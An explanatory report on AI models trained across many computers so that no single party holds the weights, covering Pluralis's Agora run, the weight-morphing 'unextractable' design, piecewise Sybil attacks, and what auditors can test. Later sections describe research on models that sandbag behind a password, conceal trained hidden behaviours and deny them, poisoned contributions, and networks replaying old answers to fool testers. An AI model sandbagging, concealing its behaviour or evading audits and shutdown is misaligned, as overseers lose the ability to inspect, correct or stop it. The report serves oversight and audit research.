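# Safety oversight, auditing and recall of AI models whose weights no single party holds

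## What does it mean that nobody holds a model's weights?

Most safety work on AI assumes that somebody has the model. The company that trained it keeps it on servers under its control, where staff can test it, study its internals, retrain it or stop it, and a regulator with a question knows whom to ask. Several groups now train language models on many computers that belong to different people and communicate over the ordinary internet. In some of these networks, each computer holds only part of the model. Pluralis Research, which builds such a network, has proposed a design that would stop any participant from putting the parts together. Such a model is harder to test, inspect, repair and shut down, and legal responsibility for it is harder to assign, though how much harder depends on the design.

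The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model's weights as the parameters with which it turns inputs into outputs. Training means adjusting these numbers, often many billions of them, until the outputs are good. The program that runs them is comparatively short and often public, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run or change the model without asking anyone. Developers have mostly chosen between two arrangements. Some publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight", and nobody can then recall the copies. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so that customers send inputs and receive outputs but never get the weights. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a third arrangement, "Protocol Learning", in which a network of participants trains the model together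 for a reward.

### Stages, replicas and full copies

A language model's weights are arranged in layers. The first layer combines the input text, converted to numbers, with its own weights and passes the result to the second layer. Each later layer does the same with the result it receives, and the last layer's result determines the output. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. A computer can run one layer without the weights of the others, using only the activations it receives. During training, a second set of numbers, called gradients, passes through the layers in the opposite direction and indicates how each weight should change to reduce the model's error. A computer can calculate the changes to its own layer from what the neighbouring layer sends, again without the other layers' weights.

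Engineers can therefore cut a model into blocks of consecutive layers, called stages, and put each stage on a different computer, a technique called pipeline parallelism. A network with S stages and R replicas (copies) of each has R × S slots to fill. With four stages and three replicas, for instance, twelve computers (nodes) run the model. Each holds about a quarter of it, and if one fails, two others still hold the same quarter. The weights that one participant holds for one stage are called a shard.

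Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used Agora, the Pluralis training system, for a public run of an 8.6-billion-parameter model. *Agora* reports that activations and gradients cross the internet between stages, while replicas of the same stage average some of their weights at intervals so that they do not drift apart. The nodes that route data through the stages hold no weights. Such a network also saves checkpoints, copies of the weights from one moment from which training or serving can restart. A stored set of checkpoints that covers every stage at the same moment is the whole model.

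Decentralised training does not always mean that nobody holds the full weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by participants who, as in Agora, could join freely. But each participant held and ran a complete copy of the model, on at least eight high-end graphics processors. Each one trained its copy alone for 30 steps, uploaded a heavily compressed summary of how the weights had changed, and then applied the combined change, which made all the copies identical again. The developers also published the checkpoints under an open licence.

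### Why splitting alone is not enough

Splitting a model into stages keeps the whole model from any one participant only as long as each participant keeps the same stage. Someone could join, copy the weights for one stage, leave, and rejoin under a new name, repeating this until they had been assigned every stage. Security researchers call attacks that use false identities Sybil attacks. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, calls this variant a piecewise Sybil attack and treats it as the main threat to a split model. Training and serving go on for so long that even an attacker with a tiny share of the nodes will eventually see every stage.

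Their answer, the unextractable protocol model (UPM), makes shards from different times useless together, though it does not try to stop anyone from collecting them. At regular intervals, it changes the weights on both sides of every stage boundary without changing the model's output. A second version of the paper (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivations and further experiments.

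### The morphing step

Each change, or morphing step, takes place at the boundary between two neighbouring stages. The first stage ends in a grid of weights (its exit matrix, V) and the next begins with another (its entry matrix, U). The procedure runs as follows:

1. Insert an identity matrix between V and U, which is the equivalent of multiplying by 1 and alters nothing.
2. Write that identity as the product of a random invertible matrix T and its inverse T⁻¹.
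3. Fold T into the first stage's weights, so that V becomes VT, and fold T⁻¹ into the second stage's, so that U becomes T⁻¹U.
4. Discard T and T⁻¹ on both sides, and repeat the whole procedure at the next interval with a fresh random matrix, on top of the changes already made.

An invented example with a boundary two numbers wide shows the effect (the boundaries in the paper's Llama test model are 2,048 numbers wide). Let the input be 1 and the first stage's exit weights be z = (3, 4), so it sends on the activation (3, 4). The second stage holds u = (1, 2), multiplies the pairs entry by entry and adds the results, giving 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. Now take T = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], which is a quarter turn. Folding T into the first stage gives (−4, 3), and folding its inverse into the second gives (−2, 1). The output is (−4) × (−2) + 3 × 1, which is still 11. Combining one stage's weights from before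 this change with the other's from after it does not give 11.

| First stage | Second stage | Output |
|---|---|---|
| old (3, 4) | old (1, 2) | 11 |
| new (−4, 3) | new (−2, 1) | 11 |
| old (3, 4) | new (−2, 1) | −2 |
| new (−4, 3) | old (1, 2) | 2 |

The attacker in the third row could repair the damage by applying T to the old half. Long and colleagues call the missing piece the bridge matrix. After a single morphing step the attacker may well know it, because the node that held the second stage had to receive the inverse in order to fold it in. After two steps the bridge is the product of two random matrices, and a newcomer has seen only the last of them. For that reason the protocol makes new arrivals wait two intervals before they get a stage, so that nobody can leave one slot and take another while the bridge is still known. (An attacker who sees the same input pass through at both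 times can calculate the bridge from the activations, a weakness with consequences for inspection too.)

Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, add a further obstacle for an attacker. They contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the main computation and add it back at the end. As a result, some weights in every stage take on the transforms from both of its boundaries, so an attacker cannot match the shards of one pair of neighbouring stages in March and the next pair in June. He needs one shard from every stage, all from the same interval or from intervals close enough that he knows the bridges.

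"Nobody holds the weights" means only that the system is supposed to prevent any one participant from having a coherent set. All of the weights still exist at every moment, spread across the nodes, and they work together to answer queries.

### Tests of the construction

Mathematically, a morphing step doesn't change the model's output. On a computer, though, each multiplication introduces a small rounding error, and these errors could add up over thousands of steps. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 morphing steps to each of two small published models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. As they went, they compared each morphed model with its original on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better), and measured the distance between the two versions' probabilities for the next word. At 32-bit precision, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. At the coarser 16-bit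 precisions, the models degraded until they were unusable, unless each node kept a high-precision copy of its weights on disk, applied the transforms to that copy and loaded a rounded version for use. This method kept the drift negligible at every precision.

The 10,000 steps correspond to about three and a half days of service if the network morphs every 30 seconds, the rate Long and colleagues used to estimate overhead. Their error analysis gives some reason to expect that longer periods are fine, because with orthogonal transforms (rotations and reflections, which never stretch anything) the bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of steps. At the 30-second rate, they estimated that morphing adds about 3% to the Llama model's response time, 0.1% to its bandwidth and 10% to its graphics memory.

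The training experiments used three sizes of a GPT-2-style model and 1.9 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, with a morphing step every half a million tokens. With orthogonal transforms, the final loss was 3.27 for the smallest model, against 3.28 without morphing, and 3.17 for the largest, against 3.16. Morphing added 1.6% to the training time. Transforms that also stretch the weights did worse, and the strongest of them ruined the training. The good results with orthogonal transforms also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The experiments used Muon, which stores an average of past gradients that a node can convert whenever the weights morph. Adam and AdamW, which are very widely used, also store the squares of past gradients. Squaring removes the signs, so a node can't do the conversion from the stored values alone.

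The attack experiment is the most important evidence for the word "unextractable". Long and colleagues assumed an attacker who had every layer of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but with adjacent layers mismatched at every boundary. Stitched together, the layers had a perplexity above 60,000, about what random weights would produce. Fine-tuning the stitched model to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to train the same model from scratch to that level. At a perplexity of 17, the share rose to roughly 80% for models stitched from orthogonal transforms.

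They call this share the excludability ratio and consider anything above 0.1 very likely out of reach for an individual attacker or coalition. That holds only if training the full model is very expensive. Sixty per cent of the cost of a 1-billion-parameter model is a modest sum, and an organisation that could afford to train a large model anyway has no need to steal it. The 60% figure also comes from ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker might spend less by freezing the collected layers and training only the missing bridge matrices, each of which has about 4 million entries in this model against a billion weights overall, but the figure does not show how much that would save. An auditor who had lawfully gathered a shard of every stage, but on different days, would face the same cost as an attacker.

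### How likely is a coherent set?

The other line of defence is probability. For a plain split network, Long and colleagues approximate the attacker's chance of collecting every stage as (pRT)^S. For a UPM built from transformer layers the approximation becomes

(T − 2)(3pR)^S

where p is the fraction of all nodes that the attacker controls, R the number of replicas of each stage, S the number of stages, and T the number of intervals over which the attacker keeps trying (T is a count here, no longer a matrix). The 3 is there because the attacker knows the bridges between adjacent intervals, so shards from three consecutive intervals can all be converted to the middle one. Within such a window the chance of landing on a given stage is about 3pR. The attacker has to manage this for all S stages in the same window, hence the exponent, and a period of T intervals contains T − 2 windows.

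The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. If there are ten stages with ten replicas each, the attacker runs ten of the 10,000 nodes in the pool, and the network runs for a million intervals (nearly a year at one every 30 seconds), then 3pR is 0.03 and the attacker's chance of success is below one in a billion. In a plain split network, the same attacker would be almost certain to succeed. If the pool shrinks to 1,000 nodes and nothing else changes, 3pR rises to 0.3. The formula then gives a value above 1 because the approximation has broken down, but the exact expression behind it gives a chance of about three in four.

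So the protection is very strong for some settings and collapses not far outside them. Long and colleagues advise keeping 3pR below about 0.2. Yet the ranges they consider realistic, with an attacker controlling up to 1% of nodes and up to 100 replicas, include combinations far above that. Replicas keep the service running when nodes drop out, but each additional replica also gives an attacker another opportunity.

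The formula assumes that the network reshuffles its nodes at every interval. The paper instead recommends that nodes keep their current stage, that newcomers wait, and that those who have waited longest go first, which should push the real risk below the formula's value. But long stays may also add a risk that the formula leaves out, though this is an inference from the construction and Long and colleagues did not test such an attack. A dishonest node that stays in one stage can log each transform instead of discarding it, and then calculate the bridges at its own boundaries for its entire stay, whereas the formula counts only bridges between adjacent intervals. An attacker with such nodes in every second stage could convert shards of the stages in between, no matter when he collected them.

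Long and colleagues acknowledge that they assume most participants are honest, and that security weakens as the dishonest share grows. They also acknowledge that they ran all their experiments as simulations on a single machine, without real network delays or side-channel attacks (where an intruder learns secrets from timing or memory use). There is good evidence that morphing preserves a small model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that a network of strangers could keep a large model from being assembled.

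### Why build it this way

The motive for keeping the full weights from everyone is financial. Training a large model costs far more than volunteers can be expected to donate, so contributors need a way to earn their costs back, and they cannot charge for a model that any of them could copy and run at home. *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (Long, 2024) proposes paying contributors in shares of the model itself. Users would need a credential to query it, the people who did the training would receive credentials first, and revenue would be shared in proportion to the work. Because the scheme depends on the model never leaving the network, Long rules out training methods that give everyone a full copy, which a single bad actor could use to end the arrangement. Keeping the weights secret protects the revenue in this design, as a contract or a company's locked server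 room does elsewhere. The code and the training data can stay public.

Long anticipates the complaint that such a model is not really open, and replies that openness about the set-up matters considerably more for interpreting a model's behaviour than access to its weights, because it guards against a poisoned model. But knowing how a model was made does not help someone who needs to look inside the finished model or stop it.

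In the UPM paper's broader impact statement, Long and colleagues write that UPMs "prevent the ability to inspect or disable model weights". They add that this rules out safety evaluations and content-moderation controls, such as searching the activations for unwanted correlations, and that it could help people who want to run harmful or unregulated AI services without fear of takedown or forensic analysis. They suggest that a diverse group of participants should jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce usage policies, and that the network should continuously evaluate and log public metrics so that outsiders can check its safety. They give this suggestion only one sentence, and they don't name a body to do the monitoring or explain how anyone would enforce a usage policy on a network whose weights, by their own account, nobody can disable.

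## Does any running system already have this property?

No publicly documented system has this property. Long and colleagues have tested unextractable models only in simulation. The closest working system is Agora, in which Pluralis spread a model's layers across other people's computers but kept at least four copies of every part on its own machines. Pluralis could therefore have put the whole model together at any time, though a contributor would have had great difficulty doing so.

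### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis trained the model, Pluralis-8B, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and Avraham and colleagues published their report in July. The model's 8.6 billion weights form 32 transformer blocks, cut into seven stages. The first stage, the head, has six blocks and the table that converts word fragments into numbers. Five body stages have four blocks each. The last stage, the tail, has another six blocks and the output layer that turns the final activations into a prediction. In 40 days the network processed 500 billion tokens of educational web text, at about 170,000 a second. (Pluralis' *What is Agora?* gives 531.8 billion. The 60,000 training steps in the technical report, at 8.4 million tokens each, come to about 503 billion.)

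Programs called trainers fed text into the head and carried all activations and gradients between the stages. Each node adjusted its own weights about every 50 seconds, once its stage had seen 2,048 pieces of text. Every 20 steps, the replicas of a stage averaged a different 5% of their weights, so averaging all of them took 400 steps, or about five and a half hours.

The engineering worked. Avraham and colleagues also trained the same design on a dedicated cluster for 27,000 steps, and its error was only slightly lower than the public run's over the same period. The public run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a conventional data-centre set-up. When a large group of contributors left at once around step 40,000, the error rose and then recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. This is one run, reported by the company that built the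 system, but it is good evidence that a model of this size can learn while its layers sit on machines that join and leave during training.

The figure of 330 contributor nodes covers the whole run. Pluralis allowed at most 60 at a time and ran 44 nodes of its own alongside them. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators, so many people must have brought more than one machine. They don't give Pluralis' share of the computing power, but their data allow an estimate. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, the head and tail, which only Pluralis ran, had 30% of the computing power. If its machines in the body stages were as powerful as those at the two ends, Pluralis supplied about 56% overall. Early in the run, Pluralis' public dashboard showed its share as 92%.

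### Who controlled what

Avraham and colleagues call the run "permissionless". Anyone could apply, but a Pluralis service called the Authorizer controlled who got in. It could check a machine's memory, connection speed and delay, and whether it was running an unmodified copy of the software. It then assigned the machine to a stage. Of the 612 clients that tried to join, 208 succeeded. The others failed mostly because the run was full. Each admitted node received a short-lived signed credential, and the other nodes refused connections from anyone without one. Pluralis could expel a node just by not renewing its credential.

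According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, contributors identified themselves with an access token from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Pluralis' *Quick Start* tells newcomers to open an account there and verify an email address, which would do little to stop someone from collecting stages under false names. About half of the admitted clients (106 of 208) later rejoined. Avraham and colleagues explain that the Authorizer sent new arrivals wherever capacity was short, but they don't say whether it sent returning nodes back to their old stage. If it didn't, a piecewise Sybil attack was possible.

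Contributors were limited in what they could collect, though, because they could join only the body stages. Pluralis ran the head on 8 nodes and the tail on 16, and kept 4 nodes in each body stage alongside roughly 12 from contributors. For the first 5,000 steps, it ran all seven stages entirely on its own machines.

Pluralis also did the averaging. Each replica sent the weights due for averaging to Pluralis nodes, which calculated the average and returned a correction for the replica to apply. Avraham and colleagues say this was for reliability, because a contributor who dropped out partway through would have left some of the weights unaveraged. Whoever does the averaging can also write a change into every replica, a side effect they don't discuss. At 5% of the weights per round, a deliberate edit to all of them could have reached the whole network in the same five and a half hours.

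Contributors also had some influence on the weights, because the averages included their weights in proportion to the work they had done. A dishonest contributor could have pushed the model in a chosen direction, though the other replicas would have diluted the effect. The Authorizer's software check was meant to keep such people out, but Pluralis' *Overview* describes defence against participants who join to disrupt training as "not yet implemented".

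Pluralis nodes saved checkpoints to cloud storage every 500 steps. Each new contributor got a link to the checkpoint for their assigned stage and used it to download the weights and optimiser state. Pluralis therefore had the checkpoints for every stage. Neither the technical report nor the joining instructions specifies how long a link stayed valid or who else could read the store, so it's unclear whether an outsider could have downloaded more than one stage.

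Pluralis could not log in to a contributor's machine or confirm directly what it was doing, so it relied on what the nodes reported and on the shared directory they used to find each other. In tests, the engineers could make nodes quit by writing a signal into that directory, but Avraham and colleagues don't mention whether the public version of the software obeyed it. Even without the signal, Pluralis could have ended the run by switching off the 24 machines at the two ends, because training needs at least one working node in every stage. This follows from the design, but nobody had to try it. Contributors would still have had any shards they had saved.

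### Did nobody hold the weights?

Avraham and colleagues write in their abstract that "no single party ever possesses the full weights", but later write that the run "was not decentralized" and that it required specific Pluralis nodes. Both statements can be true only if a "party" is a single computer. No computer in the training network had more than one stage, but Pluralis had at least four replicas of every stage throughout the run, plus the checkpoints. Pluralis could therefore have assembled the model and handed it to a tester or a court, so for the purposes of oversight it held the weights of Pluralis-8B. Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, which describes a newer version of Agora, claims only that no *contributor* holds the complete weights, which would have been a fair description of Pluralis-8B.

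Avraham and colleagues mention unextractable models only as an extension of their approach and don't say whether the run used morphing. Almost all the evidence suggests it didn't. Their detailed list of the run's settings includes time limits and the size of data packets but no morphing interval, and the run used AdamW, which is hard to combine with morphing.

The best evidence comes from a measurement Pluralis made for another purpose. The researchers compared snapshots of the weights taken 500 steps apart and found that a stage's average weights had moved about as far as its replicas differed from one another at any given moment. That distance is small. A random rotation between snapshots would have mixed many of the weights and moved them much further, so there probably wasn't one, unless the researchers kept the transforms and undid them before measuring. Pluralis could settle the question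 by saying whether it applied such rotations.

If morphing was off, contributors couldn't get the full model mainly because Pluralis reserved the head and tail for itself. A contributor who kept rejoining until he had seen all five body stages would have had 20 of the 32 blocks. Trained weights change slowly from step to step, so blocks collected close together in time would have fitted together reasonably well. He would then have had to train a new head and tail. Avraham and colleagues don't estimate the cost of that training, and it can't be estimated from the UPM experiments, because they assumed an attacker who had every layer.

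This protection may not last. Avraham and colleagues note that their compression method makes the head about as light as a body stage, which could allow contributors to run it. Each stage that Pluralis opens to contributors gives an attacker more of the model, and without morphing, the published design has nothing to replace the lost protection.

### What became of the finished model

Much less is public about Pluralis-8B after 23 June. Avraham and colleagues link to the code and the dashboard but do not mention any release of the weights. The word "open" in their description refers to who could take part. According to the joining instructions, participants download the weights from Pluralis' own cloud storage, one stage at a time, and use a Hugging Face token only to establish identity, although the *Quick Start* says the token is needed to download the model weights. These documents do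 not show whether Pluralis has kept the full model to itself, deleted it or given it to someone else.

It also cannot be established whether anyone serves the model. Pluralis' website describes its aim as models that networks of participants train, serve and own together, and its paper *A Third Path* defines Protocol Learning as covering both training and inference (running the finished model). The system in the technical report only does training. It has no component for answering users' queries and no way to issue or check the credentials that Long proposed to sell. There is no working example of inference, the half of the idea that would bring in money and expose the public to the model.

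Avraham and colleagues report no safety tests. They judge the run by its training error, because they wanted to show that the system works, not to produce a leading model. They monitored hardware, network traffic, gradients and error, and their dashboard had a section for standard benchmark scores, which was still empty early in the run. They don't describe any training beyond the first, general phase, though developers normally use later training to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An 8-billion-parameter model at that stage is probably not very dangerous, so the missing tests are no cause for alarm. But their absence also means that nobody has yet shown how to run a safety evaluation on such a network.

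### Distributed, decentralised and split

Much of the confusion comes from the word "decentralised". Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose distinguishing it from "distributed". In distributed training, a central entity coordinates computers in several distant places, as OpenAI did across data centres for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, community members provide the computers and no central entity coordinates them. They add that no training protocol was fully decentralised when they wrote.

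Pluralis-8B doesn't fit neatly into either. Kryś and colleagues also chart training runs by the number of parties that contribute and the number of places they compute in, and Pluralis-8B would count as decentralised on that chart. It would not under their written definition, because Pluralis coordinated it. They say a network can remain centralised either because it synchronises the model through a single server or because an organisation assigns the work, monitors the machines and manages resources. Pluralis-8B clearly had the second kind of centralisation, and something close to the first, since a handful of one company's machines did the averaging.

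Neither term specifies who has the weights. Kryś and colleagues' example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained with contributors in many locations who synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The methods Kryś and colleagues describe rely on data parallelism, in which every contributing site has a complete copy of the model, as in Covenant-72B. A split network under one operator, such as Pluralis-8B, is closer to an ordinary company model in terms of who has the weights, even though strangers do part of the computing.

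Pluralis has since made Agora less centralized in one way and more centralized in another. In September 2026 it tested a new version on a 13-billion-parameter model, with 62.4 billion tokens. Nodes now send activations directly to one another. Previously everything passed through the trainers, all of which the dashboard had listed as Pluralis' own, so the company has lost a point from which it could observe the entire flow. But nodes now find each other through the Metadata Store, a central directory on Pluralis' servers. In the earlier run the participating machines maintained the directory among themselves, and it slowed down about tenfold when contributors joined.

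Pluralis writes in its *Overview* that training should continue, more slowly, even if a government got cloud providers to cancel their contracts at short notice. Pluralis-8B could not have met that goal because its head and tail were on rented cloud machines. The new version would also have trouble if the Metadata Store went down, because nodes refresh their list of neighbours from it about every 30 seconds and use it to arrange the averaging.

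The table compares both versions of Agora with Covenant-72B and the unextractable design that Long and colleagues propose. The entries on stopping Agora are inferences from its architecture.

| Control point | Pluralis-8B | Agora, September 2026 version | Covenant-72B | UPM, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Pluralis | Pluralis | Anyone with the hardware | Newcomers wait two intervals for a stage |
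| Checkpoints | Pluralis has all stages, a contributor gets one | Not stated | All participants, and the public | Each node has its own stage |
| Serving | No service described | No service described | Anyone with a copy | The nodes together, for users with credentials |
| Updates | Pluralis averages its own and contributors' weights | Replicas of a stage average their weights, under unstated control | Participants jointly in training, then anyone on their own copy | The nodes together |
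| Stopping | Pluralis, by switching off the head and tail | Probably Pluralis, by closing the Metadata Store | Nobody, once copies are public | Nobody, by the proposers' own account |

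## What can an outside tester establish, and about which version of the model?

Testers can query a model without having its weights. If a split network served its model to the public, anyone with a credential could send inputs and read outputs, as customers do with a company's model. No unextractable model is known to be in service, so nobody has tested one this way. The experiments described here used ordinary models, and applying their results to split models is inference.

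A tester with black-box access can use test questions to measure what the model can do, for instance whether it can write working malicious code. The tester can also try to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming), and repeat both kinds of test after release to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Monitoring other people's requests is harder, because the middle stages of a split network handle only activations. Monitoring all requests as text would require the cooperation of whoever handles the text at the two ends.

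A single harmful answer proves that the model can give one, but harmless answers are much weaker evidence that it can't. If a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from real user requests and gets no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. On a service with a million requests a day, that would be 3,000 harmful answers a day. Random prompts might also never trigger a fault that appears only after a particular phrase.

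### How much does access to the weights add?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need more than this. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards failure, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to check whether it still has harmful abilities that the developer tried to train away, or look for a concept in its internal representations. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If no classifier can tell from these representations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics than any set of sample conversations.

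Casper and colleagues base this argument on a survey of methods and did not measure how much better auditors do with more access. They also concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. Other researchers have since tried to measure the difference with auditing games, in which one team plants a secret in a model and another team looks for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found a hidden objective in a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Four teams and one model are too few to show what each form of access contributed.

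A second game gives a strong reason not to rely on black-box tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. A red team prepared five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers. They could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. They identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

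The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a weaker model, which defeated the black-box methods. The probes did better, but the distracting habits set off false alarms. In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, but still got only two of the five right. Training on a single correct example from the test in question did restore every sandbagger to its full ability. However, training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at recovering hidden ability than at proving that a model had hidden it. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model develops on its own.

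The results of AuditBench seem to favour black-box testing. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings in plain text, without the usual chat format, for the target model to continue. No tool that read or altered activations did as well. One that steered the target towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted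 to faults they didn't have.

The black-box tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and were then given the tougher of two kinds of training against confession. On those, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. In some runs, the agent failed to use relevant evidence that the internal tools had turned up, so a better investigator might succeed more often with them. All the behaviours were narrow additions to a finished model, which may make them easier to find than behaviour that develops throughout training.

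When testers are looking for odd behaviour, lacking the weights probably hinders them less than Casper and colleagues' argument suggests. It hinders them more when a model may be hiding what it can do, because the method that worked in that case was retraining, which an outsider can't do on a split model without the nodes' help. The network's choice of interface also matters, because the best AuditBench tool needs to send raw text and wouldn't work with a service that wraps every request in a chat format. An unextractable model could accept raw text without revealing its weights.

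### What a public recipe reveals

In *A Third Path*, Pluralis claims that its approach offers "far stronger auditability" than sharing a model's final weights. The claim rests on Long's argument that making the design, the data mix and any alterations public removes the entire risk of poisoned models (models with dangerous behaviour hidden in them).

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models but not the training data, so outsiders can't check what the models were trained on. Casper and colleagues report that researchers with access to widely used training sets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. In AuditBench, half of the models learned their hidden behaviour from 40,000 documents that described it, so an auditor with those documents could have learned about the behaviour by reading them.

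But the recipe and the weights allow different audit methods, which Casper and colleagues list. With the recipe (the code, data and documentation), an auditor can examine how the developer worked and design better tests, but can't run a single test question, attack the model, study its internals or fine-tune it. The weights allow all four but don't reveal the training data. Neither kind of access is stronger overall, and a developer can publish both. The split model looks better in a comparison with Llama because Llama comes without its recipe. It is harder to audit than a model released with both its weights and its recipe.

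An auditor also can't determine from a model's recipe how the model will behave, such as how the finished Pluralis-8B responds to a request for help with a poison. The auditor could follow the recipe and test the result, at roughly the cost of the original training, but it would be a different model. Long himself notes that the same layer can give slightly different results on the same data because of rounding and the order of additions. In a public run, the weights also depend on which machines took part and when they dropped out. Pluralis' comparison run had a similar error, which is reassuring about the method but is little evidence about any particular behaviour. For an audit of one specific system, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access to the trained model as the minimum.

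The weakest part of the claim is that any alterations are known. The public recipe describes only what participants were supposed to do, and a dishonest contributor can send false gradients without touching the public data. Long warns in the same paper that participants may do this to change how the model behaves. The network would have to check every contribution, and Long wrote in December 2024 that there was no effective way to prove such computations for the largest models. He instead proposes that contributors pay a deposit, which is destroyed if recalculating a random sample of their work shows an error larger than a set tolerance. That would deter laziness and crude sabotage, but it might not catch someone who kept each false contribution within the tolerance.

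### Which model did the tester test?

An audit report is useful only if readers know which model it covers. For an ordinary model, the tester can record a hash of the weight file, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Anyone with the file can later recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

Identifying the tested version by a hash of its weights fails for an unextractable model. With a morphing step every 30 seconds, the weights and their hash change 86,400 times in a 30-day month, although the model's behaviour stays the same. If training continues, the behaviour changes too, and a tester can't tell from the hash whether a change came from morphing or from training.

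Testers and users may also be served by different replicas of the model's parts. The replicas in the Pluralis-8B run were never exactly alike, because they averaged only part of their weights at a time. Multiplying the numbers of nodes in the run's seven stages gives roughly 134 million routes through the network, each strictly speaking a slightly different model. A network would presumably make the replicas identical before serving a finished model. But if one node in a stage of 16 then altered its shard, only about one answer in 16 would pass through it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the results of black-box audits as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, a guarantee that holds only if testers and users get the same model.

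Instead of a hash, a node could publish the lengths of the weight vectors in its shard as a fingerprint. Orthogonal transforms preserve these lengths. In the earlier example, a quarter turn changed the exit weights from (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and both have length 5. The list would stay the same, apart from rounding errors, through any number of morphing steps, and would usually change if someone retrained the weights. This follows from the mathematics, but nobody has tried it. Different weights can have the same lengths, and an outsider would have to trust the node to report them honestly.

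### Comparing this month's answers with last month's

It is more practical to compare outputs, which morphing is designed to preserve. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for customers who want to know whether a company is serving the model it advertises. The customer collects answers from the service and from a reference, usually a copy of the published weights, and the test checks whether both sets could have come from the same model. Nobody can run a private copy of an unextractable model, but a tester can use the same service's earlier answers as the reference.

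Suppose a tester asks the network a question with a one-word answer, ten times in September and ten times in October. In September the answer is "yes" nine times and "no" once. In October it is "yes" three times and "no" seven times. The test, simplified here to one question and one word, runs as follows:

1. Ten answers form 45 pairs. In September, 36 of the pairs agree, a share of 0.80.
2. In October, 24 of the 45 pairs agree, a share of 0.53.
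3. Pairing every September answer with every October answer gives 100 pairs, of which 34 agree, a share of 0.34.
4. The distance between the months is 0.80 + 0.53 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.65. If the model hasn't changed, answers should agree about as often between months as within them, and the distance should be near zero.
5. To find out whether chance could explain 0.65, the tester mixes all 20 answers and deals them into two groups of ten. About 2% of all possible deals give a distance at least as large. That is below the usual threshold of 5%, so he concludes that the answers have changed.

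The full version uses 25 prompts, with ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each, and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. In simulations, it detected changes such as coarser number formats and hidden watermarks with a median success rate of 77.4%, while raising a false alarm 5% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services for Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

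The tester in the example knows that something changed but not what. The network may have continued training, switched to a coarser number format or added hidden instructions to every prompt, or a node may have altered its shard. He should treat September's safety results as out of date and repeat the tests. If he had found no difference, he would have learned less, because even the full version of the test misses about a quarter of the changes that Gao and colleagues tried. It also can't detect a change in behaviour that none of its prompts bring out.

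Morphing alone probably wouldn't trigger this test. The test had trouble distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision, so it is unlikely to detect the much smaller drift that Long and colleagues measured, although a month of morphing every 30 seconds, as they did, would take more than eight times as many steps as they tried. But if the network kept training the same weights it served, the model would repeatedly fail the comparison, and the tester couldn't distinguish a malicious change from the ordinary ones. For the test to be useful, the network would have to freeze a version for public use, announce each replacement and give testers time to examine it.

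The September sample is also a sound baseline only if nobody had already tampered with the model. If a contributor poisoned it in August, the September and October answers will still match. And if the tester sends the same prompts every month, dishonest people running the network could recognise them and replay old answers. The tester could avoid this by collecting September answers to several hundred prompts, keeping the list secret and sending only unused prompts from it each month.

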